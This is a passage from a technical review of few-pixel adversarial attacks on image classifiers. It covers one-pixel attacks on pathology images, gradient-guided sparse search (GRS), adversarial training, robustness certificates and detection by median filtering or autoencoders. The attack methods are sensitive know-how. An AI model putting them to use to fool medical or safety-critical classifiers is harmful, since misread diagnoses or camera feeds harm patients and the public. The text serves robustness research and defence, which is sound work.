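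The 173 successes on normal pictures are also doubtful. The 2020 paper gives a median final score of 0.31 for the 205 pictures, but the median would be above 0.5 if 84% of them had ended above it. Perhaps 173 is the number that stayed below 0.5, which would leave 32 successes and fit the reported average of 0.36. In either case, one pixel often made this classifier miss a dividing cell but almost never made it report one in normal tissue. Korpihalkola and colleagues suspect that the network learned to detect large dark blobs, which a single pixel can't create.

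### Which colours and positions work

Most of the successful pixels were very easy to see. In 2,214 of the attacks on mitosis pictures, the search produced a pure yellow pixel (red and green at 255, blue at 0), whereas the tissue in these pictures is mostly red and brown.

Alatalo and colleagues measured how much each pixel stood out by comparing its colour with the average colour of its neighbours. The attacks that most lowered the mitosis score used colours very different from those around them. But some pixels that stood out just as much lowered the score by less than 0.2.

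In mitosis pictures, the successful pixels also clustered near the centre, around column 32 and row 29. IBM had trained the classifier on pictures centred on the labelled dividing cells, so it had learned to detect them there.

The best pixels to attack also formed a checkerboard pattern. In 5,334 of the 5,343 attacks on mitosis pictures, the best pixel was in an even row and an even column. By chance, only about a quarter would be. The pattern was weaker for normal pictures, with 61.4% of the best pixels at even coordinates. Alatalo and colleagues first suspected a bug in their program, but found none. Their likely explanation is that some of the network's layers move their kernels two pixels at a time, so pixels in even rows and columns are always multiplied by the same few kernel weights, while other pixels are multiplied by different ones. If the network is sensitive at those few weights,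 the weakness repeats across the whole picture.

A failed attack can mean that no pixel would have worked, or that the search missed one that would have. To find out which, Alatalo and colleagues tested a few hand-picked pictures almost exhaustively. A picture of this size allows 68.7 billion one-pixel changes, so they tried only every fifth value of each colour channel. That still left 576 million changes per picture, which took about five hours to test on one graphics processor.

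In one mitosis picture, the best change lowered the score from 0.987 to 0.269, and every pixel with a meaningful effect lay inside the dark spot in the middle. In another mitosis picture, which had a larger dark spot, the best of the 576 million changes lowered the score only from 0.99998 to 0.99979, so a better search would hardly have helped.

The normal pictures differed in a similar way. One had a dark spot in the middle, and changing a single pixel raised its score from 0.091 to 0.864, perhaps by making the spot look bigger. Another started at 0.0000004 and never got above 0.000001. These are only a few examples, but they fit the low success rate on normal tissue, since most normal pictures have no such spot for an attacker to exploit.

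### Searching for a wrong label and a matching colour together

The yellow pixels were easy to see, as the Finnish group later acknowledged. In a second attack, Korpihalkola, Sipola and Kokkonen, in *Color-Optimized One-Pixel Attack Against Digital Pathology Images*, therefore searched for a pixel that fools the classifier and also resembles its surroundings. For a mitosis picture, the search minimises

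cost = w₁ × g + w₂ × h,

where g is the classifier's mitosis score and h is the colour difference. The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each goal counts. For a normal picture, 1 − g replaces g, because the attacker wants a high score. The colour difference is

h = √(((r − r̄)² + (g′ − ḡ)² + (b − b̄)²) / 3),

where r, g′ and b are the new pixel's red, green and blue values, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and r̄, ḡ and b̄ are the averages of its eight neighbours.

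For mitosis pictures, Korpihalkola and colleagues set the weights to 0.6 for the score and 0.4 for the colour. Suppose the neighbours average (120, 60, 90) on the usual scale of 0 to 255. A pure yellow pixel has a colour difference of 0.57, and a brown one at (100, 100, 0) has 0.23. If yellow lowers the mitosis score to 0.05 and brown lowers it only to 0.20, their costs are

yellow: 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.57 = 0.26
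brown: 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.23 = 0.21.

The search picks brown pixels, although yellow ones fool the classifier more thoroughly. In the experiment, the most successful pixels were brown, with red and green values near 100 and blue near 0.

But the attack succeeded far less often. After the attack, the median score for the mitosis pictures was still 0.94. A tenth of them scored 0.12 or below and a fifth scored 0.67 or below, so between 10% and 20% changed label. None of the normal pictures changed label, and their highest score was 0.43.

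| | First attack | Colour-optimised attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mitosis pictures attacked | 5,343 | 1,771 |
| Share that became "normal" | 64% to 72% | 10% to 20% |
| Normal pictures attacked | 80,725 | 2,849 |
| Share that became "mitosis" | at most 0.4% | 0% |
| Most common or most successful colour on mitosis pictures | bright yellow | brown |

The two goals do conflict, because this classifier reacts most to pixels that stand out, but the conflict probably doesn't explain the whole drop. The colour difference can't exceed 1, so even the most glaring pixel adds at most 0.4 to the total that the formula minimises. Lowering the mitosis score from 0.97 to 0.05 subtracts 0.55. A glaring pixel that works that well therefore always gets a lower total than a well-matched one that doesn't change the score.

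If the search often ended without a working pixel, it may have missed glaring pixels that would have worked. It began with colours within 50 levels of the neighbours' average and ran for at most 20 rounds, while the first attack began with colours from the full range and ran for up to 100 rounds. However, this search used 1,500 candidates instead of 200. A fair measure of the trade-off would use the same search and change only the weights.

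Korpihalkola and colleagues did not test whether people overlook the new pixels. They assumed that a colour close to the neighbours' average is hard to see, which is not always true. On the border between a dark cell and pale tissue, the average is a medium tone that may match neither side. They concede that the surroundings make the pixel noticeable in their example of an attack on a normal picture.

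### Spreading the change over five pixels

An attacker can also change more pixels so that each change is fainter. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2019), in *Attacking convolutional neural network using differential evolution*, changed five pixels and penalized the total amount of change. They fooled three CIFAR-10 networks on 61% to 72% of pictures, and AlexNet on 31.87% of ImageNet pictures.

On CIFAR-10, the five-pixel attack changed each colour value of the five pixels by about 19 levels on average, compared with 123 to 145 levels for the one-pixel attack on the same three types of network. Each changed pixel was therefore much fainter. The total change was also smaller, at about 290 levels across the five pixels' 15 colour values, compared with 370 to 435 across the single pixel's three.

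Su and colleagues argue that a one-pixel change is hard to hide because "all attack strength concentrates on the single modified pixel". They support this with example pictures, in which few or none of the five pixels are noticeable, but they did not test the pictures on viewers.

### What people notice

Nguyen-Son and colleagues did ask people about one-pixel attacks. Their system, OPA2D, creates such attacks, detects them and repairs the pictures. To create an attack, it pushes each pixel's colour towards the opposite extreme and measures how far the classifier's confidence falls. It then takes the 30 most sensitive pixels and searches for a colour close to the original that changes the label.

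According to a second-hand summary of the study, 81.04% of participants noticed the older one-pixel attack and 49% noticed the OPA2D version. This suggests that a closer colour match makes the pixel harder to notice, but many people still see it. The summary doesn't give the number of participants, the exact task, the size of the pictures on screen or the false alarm rate. Without the false alarm rate, the 49% is hard to interpret, because people guessing on a yes-or-no question would flag about half of all pictures, altered or not.

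According to the same summary, OPA2D's automatic detector caught the older attack 99.33% of the time and the new one 100% of the time. The repair step succeeded on 92% and 95.33%, respectively. If these second-hand figures are right, the closer colour match made the attack harder for people to notice but no harder for the program to detect.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Hide and Seek*, ran a much larger study of what people notice, but it did not include a one-pixel attack. They applied 20 attacks to pictures from six datasets and collected 1,526 responses from computer science students, who each judged about 20 pictures or pairs of pictures. One group saw each altered picture next to the original. A second group saw three clean pictures from the same dataset for reference, and a third group saw only the pictures they had to judge.

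| | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original alongside | 75.9% | 5.23% |
| Other clean pictures for reference | 62.2% | 12.46% |
| No reference | 67.9% | 23.70% |

Liu and colleagues were surprised that people with no reference caught more attacks than people with three clean examples, and they conclude that unfamiliar viewers are not easier to fool. But the people with no reference had a detection rate only 6 points higher and a false alarm rate 11 points higher, so they seem to have been more suspicious rather than better at telling altered pictures from clean ones.

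### Whether changing fewer pixels hides an attack

Alatalo and colleagues describe the yellow pixels in the tissue images as easy for a person to see. These pixels are a clear counterexample to the common assumption that an attack is harder to see when it changes fewer pixels. Morshed and colleagues, for example, introduce the one-pixel attack as one that misleads a classifier "without producing perceptible changes to the image".

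The results of Liu and colleagues also contradict the assumption that changing fewer pixels makes an attack harder to see. One attack by Carlini and Wagner changed about 65% of the pixels very slightly, and people who could compare the image with the original noticed it only 23.3% of the time. A small square patch changed about 6% of the pixels, and people noticed it 98.9% of the time. The comparison is somewhat unfair to patches because this one is a backdoor trigger, which must be conspicuous enough for a network to respond to it reliably.

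Across all the attacks, the share of changed pixels had little to do with how often people noticed the changes. Liu and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. When people could see the original alongside, detection had a correlation of −0.16 with the share of changed pixels and 0.80 with the straight-line distance (L2), which also depends on how much each pixel changes. Without the original, the correlations were −0.30 and 0.45.

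The assumption does hold among attacks of the same kind. When Liu and colleagues looked only at attacks that spread noise over the picture, the correlation with the share of changed pixels was 0.74 for viewers with clean examples and 0.60 for viewers with no reference. Within this group, attacks that changed fewer pixels also tended to make smaller changes overall. Changing fewer pixels therefore seems to help only if the attacker doesn't also change each pixel more, and one-pixel attacks usually make a large change to their pixel.

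People can also notice faint changes if they cover the whole picture. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) showed 330 people 50 bird pictures each. When every colour value could move by up to 8 levels out of 255, people noticed the change more than 80% of the time, but they almost always missed changes of 1 level. The participants had seen examples beforehand, and the 50 pictures were ten originals and four altered versions of each, which probably made the changes easier to spot. They did not test single-pixel changes, so their results don't show how visible one strongly changed pixel is.

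Whether people can see a single changed pixel depends largely on the background and on the size of the picture on screen. Liu and colleagues found that people noticed most attacks more easily on plain backgrounds, and that small patches were harder to spot in larger pictures. For the test, they had enlarged the smallest pictures to four times their size. If a tissue picture 64 pixels wide filled 10 centimetres of screen, each pixel would be a square about 1.6 millimetres wide. At one screen pixel per picture pixel, the square would be only about a quarter of a millimetre wide on a typical monitor. A pathologist who views the whole slide at low magnification may not see the pixel, because the display merges it with its neighbours.

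## Changing a few pixels: how today's robust classifiers are tested

The one-pixel attack changes the label of roughly a quarter to a third of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. An attacker who can change five or ten pixels can change the label of nearly all of them, and researchers use attacks of this size to measure how robust a classifier is. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* introduced a recent method, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), and compared it with the existing standard on 17 classifiers.

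### Why it is hard to choose the pixels

A CIFAR-10 picture contains about 9.3 trillion sets of five pixels and about 5.5 × 10⁴¹ sets of 20. For an ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the number of sets of 50 has 171 digits. The attacker must also choose a colour for every pixel in the set. Testing each pixel alone and combining the best ones is unreliable, because the effect of one change can depend on the others.

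Limiting the number of changed pixels also makes it hard to improve an attack in small steps. If two altered pictures each have five changed pixels, all in different places, a blend of the two has ten. An attack limited to five therefore has to jump from one set of pixels to another. This problem doesn't arise when the limit is on how much each value changes. If two pictures each differ from the original by at most 4 grey levels per value, any blend of them does too, so an attack can move smoothly from one to the other.

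The gradient is a poor guide to these jumps, as the toy image showed earlier. In full, the bound on its error for a single pixel is

|Δm − ⟨gᵢ, v⟩| ≤ λᵢC/2.

Here Δm is the true change in the margin when pixel i changes by v, with colour values rescaled from 0 to 1. gᵢ is the gradient at that pixel, and ⟨gᵢ, v⟩, summed over the colour channels, is the gradient's linear estimate of Δm. As before, C is the number of channels and λᵢ measures how fast the gradient changes with the pixel's colour.

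The bound comes from following the pixel from its old colour to its new one, along a path of length ‖v‖. The gradient changes by at most λᵢ‖v‖ by the end of the path, and by at most half of that on average. Multiplying the average change by the path's length gives at most λᵢ‖v‖²/2. None of the C channels can change by more than 1, so ‖v‖² is at most C.

The error for a colour pixel can therefore reach 1.5λᵢ. If each channel changed by only 4/255, the maximum error would be about 4,000 times smaller. A full change is guaranteed to lower the margin only if the fall predicted from the gradient is larger than λᵢC/2.

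Nobody estimated λᵢ for these networks, but *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compared predicted and true changes directly, on pictures that a trial search had not yet broken. The correlation between the two was only 0.10 to 0.28 on nine CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers trained to resist attacks, and −0.21 to 0.04 on five ImageNet networks. A correlation of 1 would mean that they always rise and fall in proportion. On one of the ImageNet networks, changing the 0.1% of pixels that looked most promising was predicted to lower the margin by 0.079 on average, but raised it by 0.053.

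### Earlier attacks and the standard ensemble

Attacks that change a few pixels are older than the one-pixel attack. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), an early example, estimates how strongly each input value affects the classifier's output and changes the most influential values. SparseFool treats the boundary between two classes as flat and looks for a few changes that move the image across it. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues, 2025) points out that both methods count colour channels separately, so their figures are not the number of pixels changed.

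PGD0 counts whole pixels. It takes a gradient step on the entire picture, keeps the k pixels that changed most and restores the rest, so it is likely to get stuck on a mediocre set of pixels. *σ-zero* (2024) replaces the count of changed values, which is always a whole number, with a smooth approximation that an attacker can reduce by following gradients. It searches for the fewest changed values that fool the classifier, rather than the most effective attack within a fixed limit.

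*Sparse-RS* (2020) attacks a classifier without using its gradients. It swaps a few randomly chosen pixels in the set it is altering for others, gives the new ones random extreme colours, and keeps the swap only if it lowers the attacker's loss, such as the margin. On CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 24 pixels, this black-box search beat every white-box attack in the comparison, although those attacks could use the network's gradients.

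The strongest white-box attack before GRS was sparse projected gradient descent (sPGD), which Zhong and Liu introduced in *Sparse-PGD* (2024). It computes a colour change for every pixel and a mask that selects which k pixels to change. To choose the mask, sPGD gives each pixel a score, adjusts the scores along the gradient, and selects the k pixels with the highest scores. It updates the colour changes using the sign of the gradient. If the attack still fails and the mask has not changed for three steps in a row, sPGD draws new random scores.

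One version of sPGD adjusts the colours only of pixels currently selected for change, while another also prepares colours for pixels that it may select later. Neither is always better, so Zhong and Liu combined both with Sparse-RS in an ensemble called sparse-AutoAttack (sAA). It runs the attacks one after another, each for up to 10,000 steps and only on pictures that the earlier attacks failed to break. A picture counts as broken if any attack succeeds.

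The three attacks fail on different networks. sPGD moves to its next candidate even when the loss gets worse, so a misleading gradient can take it far from a successful change. Sparse-RS never accepts a worse picture, but it spends many attempts on poor pixels when the gradient would have pointed to good ones. On one CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy was 80.5% under the better version of sPGD and 61.4% under Sparse-RS. On an ImageNet network the order reversed, with 30.5% for sPGD and 40.3% for Sparse-RS.

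### One step of GRS

GRS combines the two approaches. It uses the gradient to decide which swaps to try, and the true loss to decide which ones to keep. It starts with k random pixels in random colours and then repeats these steps:

1. It computes the gradient for the current altered picture. Each unchanged pixel gets an add score, the predicted fall in the margin if that pixel took its best extreme colour. Each changed pixel gets a drop score, the predicted amount that its change currently contributes.
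2. It draws some pixels to add, favouring high add scores, and the same number to drop, favouring low drop scores.
3. It restores the dropped pixels and colours the new ones by the gradient's sign. A channel goes to its maximum if raising it should lower the margin, and to zero otherwise.
4. It runs the classifier on the new picture and keeps the swap only if the loss has fallen.
5. After a rejected swap, it sets those pixels aside until it accepts another swap or runs short of candidates.

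The add score for pixel i is

Φᵢ = Σ_c max(−g_ic(1 − x_ic), g_ic x_ic),

where x_ic is the pixel's original value in channel c and g_ic is the gradient there. For each channel, the formula compares the predicted gain from going to 1 with the gain from going to 0 and takes the larger. The drop score is κⱼ = −⟨gⱼ, vⱼ⟩.

GRS draws each pixel with a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the pixel's score in standard deviations from the average. When choosing pixels to drop, it first reverses the sign of z. A lower T, called the temperature, makes the draw follow the ranking more closely. GRS uses T = 4 for adding, so a pixel one standard deviation better than another is only 1.28 times as likely to be drawn. For dropping it uses T = 1, which raises the factor to 2.72, because the drop ranking is more accurate. On four robust ImageNet networks, the drop ranking had a correlation of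 0.63 to 0.65 with the true effects, compared with 0.06 to 0.12 for the add ranking.

The toy image of a dog, with grey values 56, 231, 24 and 2, illustrates the steps. Its dog score is 377.15 higher than its ship score and 534.7 higher than its cat score. The margin is the smaller of these two leads, 377.15. The lead over ship has the gradient (1.5, 1.05, 1.9, 0.3), and the lead over cat has the gradient (1.3, 1.8, 2.0, −2.0).

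Suppose the budget is two pixels, GRS swaps one pixel at a time, and it starts with pixels 1 and 3 set to black. The runner-up class is ship, and the margin is 247.55. The add scores are 242.55 for pixel 2 and 0.6 for pixel 4, both of which would turn black. The drop scores are 84 for pixel 1 and 45.6 for pixel 3. With two candidates to add and two to drop, GRS has a 62% chance of picking the better one when adding and an 88% chance when dropping. In this run, it picks the worse pixel to add.

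| Step | Restore | Change | Old margin | New margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 to black | 247.55 | 292.55 | Rejected |
| 2 | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 to black | 247.55 | 70.9 | Accepted |
| 3 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 to white | 70.9 | −387.1 | Accepted; the label is now cat |

When the first swap fails, GRS rejects it, whereas an attack that accepted every step would have moved to the worse picture. GRS then sets pixels 3 and 4 aside, so it has to try the other pair. The second swap makes cat the runner-up, which changes the gradient. Pixel 4 now has an add score of 506 and should turn white instead of black. White would also have worked in the first step, taking the margin to −44.1, but the gradient then pointed to black.

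A simplified calculation shows how much it helps to reject bad swaps. Suppose 50 of 1,024 pixels are helpful, the budget is 20 pixels, and the attack needs ten helpful pixels at once to succeed. If the gradient carries no information and the attack accepts every step, it succeeds at most about once in 70 million steps. A search that swaps random pixels and keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps. It finds its first helpful pixel after about 20 tries, because roughly 5% of the remaining pixels are helpful, and the tenth takes about 45 tries.

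### How many pictures survive

The comparison used 1,000 or 2,000 CIFAR-10 test images per network and 1,000 ImageNet images, none of which had been used to tune GRS. Each attack had 10,000 steps. The table gives robust accuracy in percent, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

| Classifier | k | Share of pixels | sPGD (better version) | Sparse-RS | sAA | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
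| CIFAR-10, standard | 5 | 0.49% | 8.7 | 6.8 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 10 | 0.98% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against faint changes (Gowal) | 20 | 1.95% | 9.4 | 7.2 | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against few-pixel attacks (sTRADES) | 20 | 1.95% | 80.5 | 61.4 | 61.3 | 58.0 |
| ImageNet, standard ResNet-50 | 20 | 0.04% | 23.9 | 20.0 | 17.6 | 17.2 |
| ImageNet, standard ResNet-50 | 50 | 0.10% | 3.7 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
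| ImageNet, robust transformer (XCiT) | 50 | 0.10% | 30.5 | 40.3 | 28.4 | 26.4 |

Standard networks lose robust accuracy quickly as the attacker is allowed to change more pixels. Against a simpler version of GRS, the standard CIFAR-10 network kept 21.8% robust accuracy at three pixels and 0.7% at eight. Zhong and Liu trained a similar network that labelled 93.9% of unaltered pictures correctly. If the network in the table is about as accurate, changing five pixels is enough to make it mislabel roughly 94% of the pictures it otherwise gets right.

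Attacks on larger pictures must change more pixels, but a much smaller share of them. Changing 20 pixels on ImageNet leaves the standard network with higher robust accuracy than changing five on CIFAR-10, even though those 20 are only one in 2,500 of the picture's pixels. Whether ImageNet networks are harder to attack therefore depends on whether one counts the changed pixels or measures their share of the picture.

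The results also fill part of the gap in the evidence on vision transformers. On ImageNet, XCiT, a type of transformer, kept 26.4% at 50 pixels, while three convolutional networks that were also trained to resist faint changes kept between 4.0% and 7.7%. The XCiT network's lead was smaller on CIFAR-10, where it kept 8.5% at 20 pixels, compared with 3.1% to 5.0% for four convolutional networks. The training methods also differ, so the transformer's design may not explain XCiT's lead on ImageNet.

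GRS came within one percentage point of sAA or beat it in 17 of the 18 main settings, and its lead was statistically significant in eight. The exception was a CIFAR-10 network on which sAA left 4.7% of pictures correctly classified and GRS left 6.4%. GRS was also faster, taking 138 to 166 seconds per 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 527 to 699 seconds for running all three sAA attacks in full.

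Most of GRS's strength comes from accepting only improvements. When *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* removed that rule, robust accuracy rose from 6.0% to 17.5% on the standard CIFAR-10 network at five pixels, and from 58.0% to 87.2% on the sTRADES network. Giving new pixels random extreme colours instead of following the gradient's sign weakened the simpler version of GRS by 0.9 to 2.5 points. It remains unexplained why GRS still beats Sparse-RS by 3.4 points on the sTRADES network, where the gradient's rankings are misleading when tested one move at a time.

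GRS requires the network's gradients, which an outside attacker may not have. Without them, the attacker can use Sparse-RS, which takes up to 10,000 queries per picture, or build the altered picture on another network. Zhong and Liu tested this transfer between two standard CIFAR-10 networks, using sPGD to change at most 20 pixels. Pictures built on one network fooled the other 40% to 57% of the time.

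These attacks are designed to measure robustness rather than to evade detection. GRS sets every colour channel of each pixel it changes to its minimum or maximum value. *USAD* detected nearly all sPGD images with 10 to 100 changed pixels.

### What training against few-pixel attacks buys

The usual way to make a classifier more robust is adversarial training, which attacks each batch of training pictures and then adjusts the network to label the altered pictures correctly. Zhong and Liu did this with 20 steps of sPGD per batch. They called the basic version sAT. A second version, sTRADES, also trains the network to give similar outputs before and after the attack. The copies GRS attacked were trained with a budget of 120 pixels, six times the budget in the test.

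Training with sAT or sTRADES made networks much more robust in Zhong and Liu's own tests on CIFAR-10. Under sAA with 20 pixels, robust accuracy was 0.0% for a standard network, 36.2% for the sAT network and 61.7% for the sTRADES network. Accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 93.9% for the standard network to 84.5% for sAT and 89.8% for sTRADES.

sAT also works on larger pictures. On traffic signs enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels, it raised robust accuracy from 0.3% to 85.4% against attacks that could change up to 600 pixels, or 1.2% of the picture. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with a limit of 200 pixels, robust accuracy rose from 0.0% to 61.2%. Both tests used only 500 pictures.

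But a network trained this way resists mainly the kind of change it was trained on, so a developer has to train against each kind of attack they expect. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) attacked 20 robust CIFAR-10 networks under four distance measures. The sTRADES network ranked first against changes to few pixels, but its robust accuracy was 0.0% when the attacker could instead change every value by up to 8/255. In the same test, 11 of the 12 networks trained only against such faint changes kept a robust accuracy between 51% and 68%. In the GRS comparison, networks trained against such changes kept at most 8.5% when the attacker could change 20 pixels freely.

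Training also takes much longer, because every batch needs its own attack. A one-step attack would be faster, but *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports that it can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist the weak attack used in training but remains vulnerable to stronger ones. The paper also finds that the loss changes much more abruptly under few-pixel attacks than under faint changes to the whole picture, which makes training less stable. It addresses this by smoothing the loss.

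### Why a failed attack proves nothing

As with the tissue pictures, a failed search does not rule out a harmful change, so more searching can lower the measured robust accuracy but never raise it. Scionis and colleagues note that a high robust accuracy can come from a strong defence or a weak attack, and the number alone is not enough to tell which.

Testing a network only with the attack used to train it can make it look much more robust than it is. Zhong and Liu tested two networks that had been trained with PGD0. When they attacked the networks with PGD0 itself, using 20 pixels, robust accuracy was 56.0% and 61.1%. Under sAA, it was 2.4% and 4.5%.

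The sTRADES network, which was trained against sPGD, is a milder case. Its accuracy stays above 80% under sPGD alone, about 20 points higher than under Sparse-RS. GRS lowers it to 58.0%, and a simpler version of GRS that runs 23,000 steps instead of 10,000 lowers it to 55.3%.

Even that figure may be far too high. Zhong and Liu also attacked an sTRADES network with two square patches of 3 by 3 pixels, and its robust accuracy fell to 46.7%. Two such patches change at most 18 pixels, so the attack also fits within a limit of 20, although they present patches as a different type of attack. The network appears to be the one that kept 61.7% robust accuracy against 20 freely chosen pixels, since both have 89.8% accuracy on unaltered pictures. If so, its true robust accuracy at 20 pixels is at most 46.7%, and the standard ensemble overstated it by at least 15 points.

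This may be because changes to neighbouring pixels reinforce each other inside the network. A search that swaps scattered pixels may never assemble a whole patch, because the first few pixels have too little effect on their own for the search to keep them. Searching only patches leaves far fewer combinations to try. A thorough test should therefore include patches even when the budget allows any set of pixels.

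### What a proof can establish

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change within a given budget alters the label of a particular picture. For the toy classifier, the proof takes a few lines. Each class score is a weighted sum, so the effects of changing different pixels simply add up. The greatest fall that each pixel can cause in the dog's two leads is:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
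|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead over ship (377.15) | 84 | 242.55 | 45.6 | 0.6 |
| Lead over cat (534.7) | 72.8 | 415.8 | 48 | 506 |

If only one pixel changes, the lead over ship cannot fall below 377.15 − 242.55 = 134.6, and the lead over cat cannot fall below 534.7 − 506 = 28.7. Both leads stay positive, so no one-pixel attack on this image can succeed. With two pixels, the lead over cat can fall to 534.7 − 506 − 415.8 = −387.1, which is the value GRS reached in the example.

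For a real network, which is not a weighted sum, a verifier can calculate a weighted sum that never exceeds the network's margin for any allowed picture. It then subtracts the k largest contributions, as in the toy example, to get a lower bound on the margin. If this bound is positive, the label is safe. If it is negative, the test is inconclusive, because the true margin may be much higher. *FocusBranch* (2026), a verifier for few-pixel attacks, uses a bound of this form.

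Loose bounds are a serious problem in practice. In the experiments of *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, an earlier method of this type often failed to prove robustness even against a one-pixel change. The paper proposes bounds that fit the set of allowed pictures more closely.

A verifier can also fix a set of pixels and prove that the label holds whatever colours they take. Checking every set of five pixels in a CIFAR-10 picture would take 9.3 trillion proofs. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) describes how to check larger sets instead, chosen so that every small set lies inside at least one of them. For example, if any two of four pixels can change, there are six pairs to check, but the sets {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} and {1, 3, 4} cover them all. Larger sets mean fewer proofs, but each proof is harder because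 more pixels can change at once.

Certified defences instead build a classifier whose robustness is easy to prove. In randomized ablation, a method by Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi, the classifier labels many copies of a picture, each showing only a small random selection of pixels, and the most common label is the final answer. Changing a pixel can affect only the labels of the copies that show it.

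If each copy shows 50 of the 1,024 pixels, an attacker who changes five pixels can affect about 22% of the copies. Each affected copy can move one vote from the winner to the runner-up, so the label is safe if the winner leads by more than about 44 percentage points. The program samples only some of the possible copies, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of statistical confidence rather than certainty. *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) guarantees that the correct label stays among the several highest-ranked ones, which is a weaker requirement than keeping first place.

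Attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy, and certificates give a lower bound. If an attack breaks 40 of 100 correctly labelled pictures and a verifier certifies 25 of the others, then between 25 and 60 of the pictures are safe. The remaining 35 are undecided, and either a better attack or a better proof could settle them. A certificate covers only the picture and the budget it was computed for, so a proof for changes to five pixels does not rule out an attack that changes six.

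## Detecting images with a few altered pixels

A defender who can't make a classifier robust can still try to catch altered pictures before anyone acts on their labels. The check that takes the least computation uses only the picture. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours, and a pixel that an attacker has pushed to an extreme often doesn't match those around it.

### Comparing a pixel with its neighbours

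A median filter is a simple way to remove isolated pixels. For each pixel, it sorts the nine values in the surrounding 3 by 3 patch and keeps the middle one. Suppose an attacker has turned the central pixel of this grey patch white:

| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | 55 | 54 |
| 50 | 255 | 53 |
| 51 | 56 | 52 |

In order, the values are 50, 51, 52, 52, 53, 54, 55, 56 and 255. The fifth is 53, so the filter replaces 255 with 53 and the white pixel disappears. If the attacker had made the pixel black instead, the filter would have replaced it with 52. Averaging would work less well. The average of the nine values is about 75, which would leave a faint bright spot and spread it to the neighbouring pixels.

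The filter can be used to detect altered pictures by having the classifier label each picture twice, once as received and once after filtering. Suppose the classifier gives the received picture a 62% probability of being a dog and 30% of being a cat, and the filtered picture 21% and 71%. The label has changed from dog to cat, so the detector raises the alarm. If the label had stayed the same, the odd pixel would not have mattered much and the detector would have let the picture through.

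Su and colleagues pointed to two published detectors that work roughly by processing a picture and classifying it again. One uses noise reduction, and the other, *Feature Squeezing*, combines smoothing with a reduction in the number of colour levels. Only the smoothing can change a pixel at 0 or 255, because rounding to fewer levels leaves those values unchanged. Su and colleagues did not expect the one-pixel attack to withstand such detectors much better than other attacks that change few pixels, though they did not measure this. They also warned that processing and reclassifying every picture could be too slow for security cameras and self-driving cars, which handle many frames per second.

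A natural highlight can also trigger the detector. In a night photograph, for example, a distant headlight might fill one pixel with a value of 250 while its eight neighbours lie between 18 and 24. The filter replaces the 250 with about 21. If the classifier relied on that pixel to recognise a car, the label may change to "ship", and the detector then flags an unaltered photograph as an attack.

A detector that checks only the pixel, without a second classification, does no better. The headlight differs from the median of its patch by 229 levels, and the attacker's white pixel differs from the median of its patch by 202, so any threshold low enough to catch the attack also flags the headlight. This detector would also flag a harmless glint on a dog's nose. The detector that compares labels would not, as long as the classifier still labeled the picture a dog with the glint removed.

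Thin objects also cause false alarms. A straight line one pixel wide fills only three of the nine pixels in each patch, so the median filter removes it. In a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, such a line could be a ship's mast or a cat's whisker. This happens less in larger pictures, where the same mast is several pixels wide.

### An odd pixel and an ordinary answer

An altered pixel can be easy to find in the picture even when the classifier's output looks normal. In the example, the white pixel differs from its surroundings by 202 levels, but the output is "dog, 62%". The network has mixed that pixel with thousands of other values, and the ten class probabilities reflect only its effect on each class, not whether the evidence for "dog" came from fur and ears or from a single white dot.

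In the 2017 attack, the three CIFAR-10 networks gave the wrong label an average probability of well over 60% on the altered Kaggle pictures, so a monitor that flagged only low-confidence answers would miss many of these attacks. It would be more likely to catch attacks on AlexNet, which gave its wrong labels much lower probabilities, but it would also flag every clean picture that AlexNet classified with low confidence.

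An altered pixel with an extreme value is easy to find only because of that value. Outside image classification, Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) attacked models of a heat exchanger by changing one input within its physical limits (*Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*). A standard outlier test detected none of the successful attacks.

### Rebuilding the picture

Unlike a median filter, an autoencoder can learn from examples what pictures show. It is a neural network that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the picture from the list. If a developer trains it only on clean pictures, it learns to rebuild common shapes and colours, but the list is too short to record a stray pixel. The rebuilt picture lacks that pixel, so comparing the two pictures reveals it. A variational autoencoder does the same with some randomness, since it compresses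 each picture into a range of likely values rather than exact ones.

Alatalo, Sipola and Kokkonen, from the Finnish group that attacked the tissue classifier, built a detector of this kind for the same tissue images. According to Morshed and colleagues, it caught 100% of the attacks. It measures the difference between the original values xᵢ and the rebuilt values x̂ᵢ with the Minkowski distance,

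d = (Σᵢ |xᵢ − x̂ᵢ|^p)^(1/p),

and worked best at p = 7. A simplified example shows why such a high power helps. A colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values. Suppose the autoencoder misses each of them by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and misses the three values of an altered pixel by 0.8.

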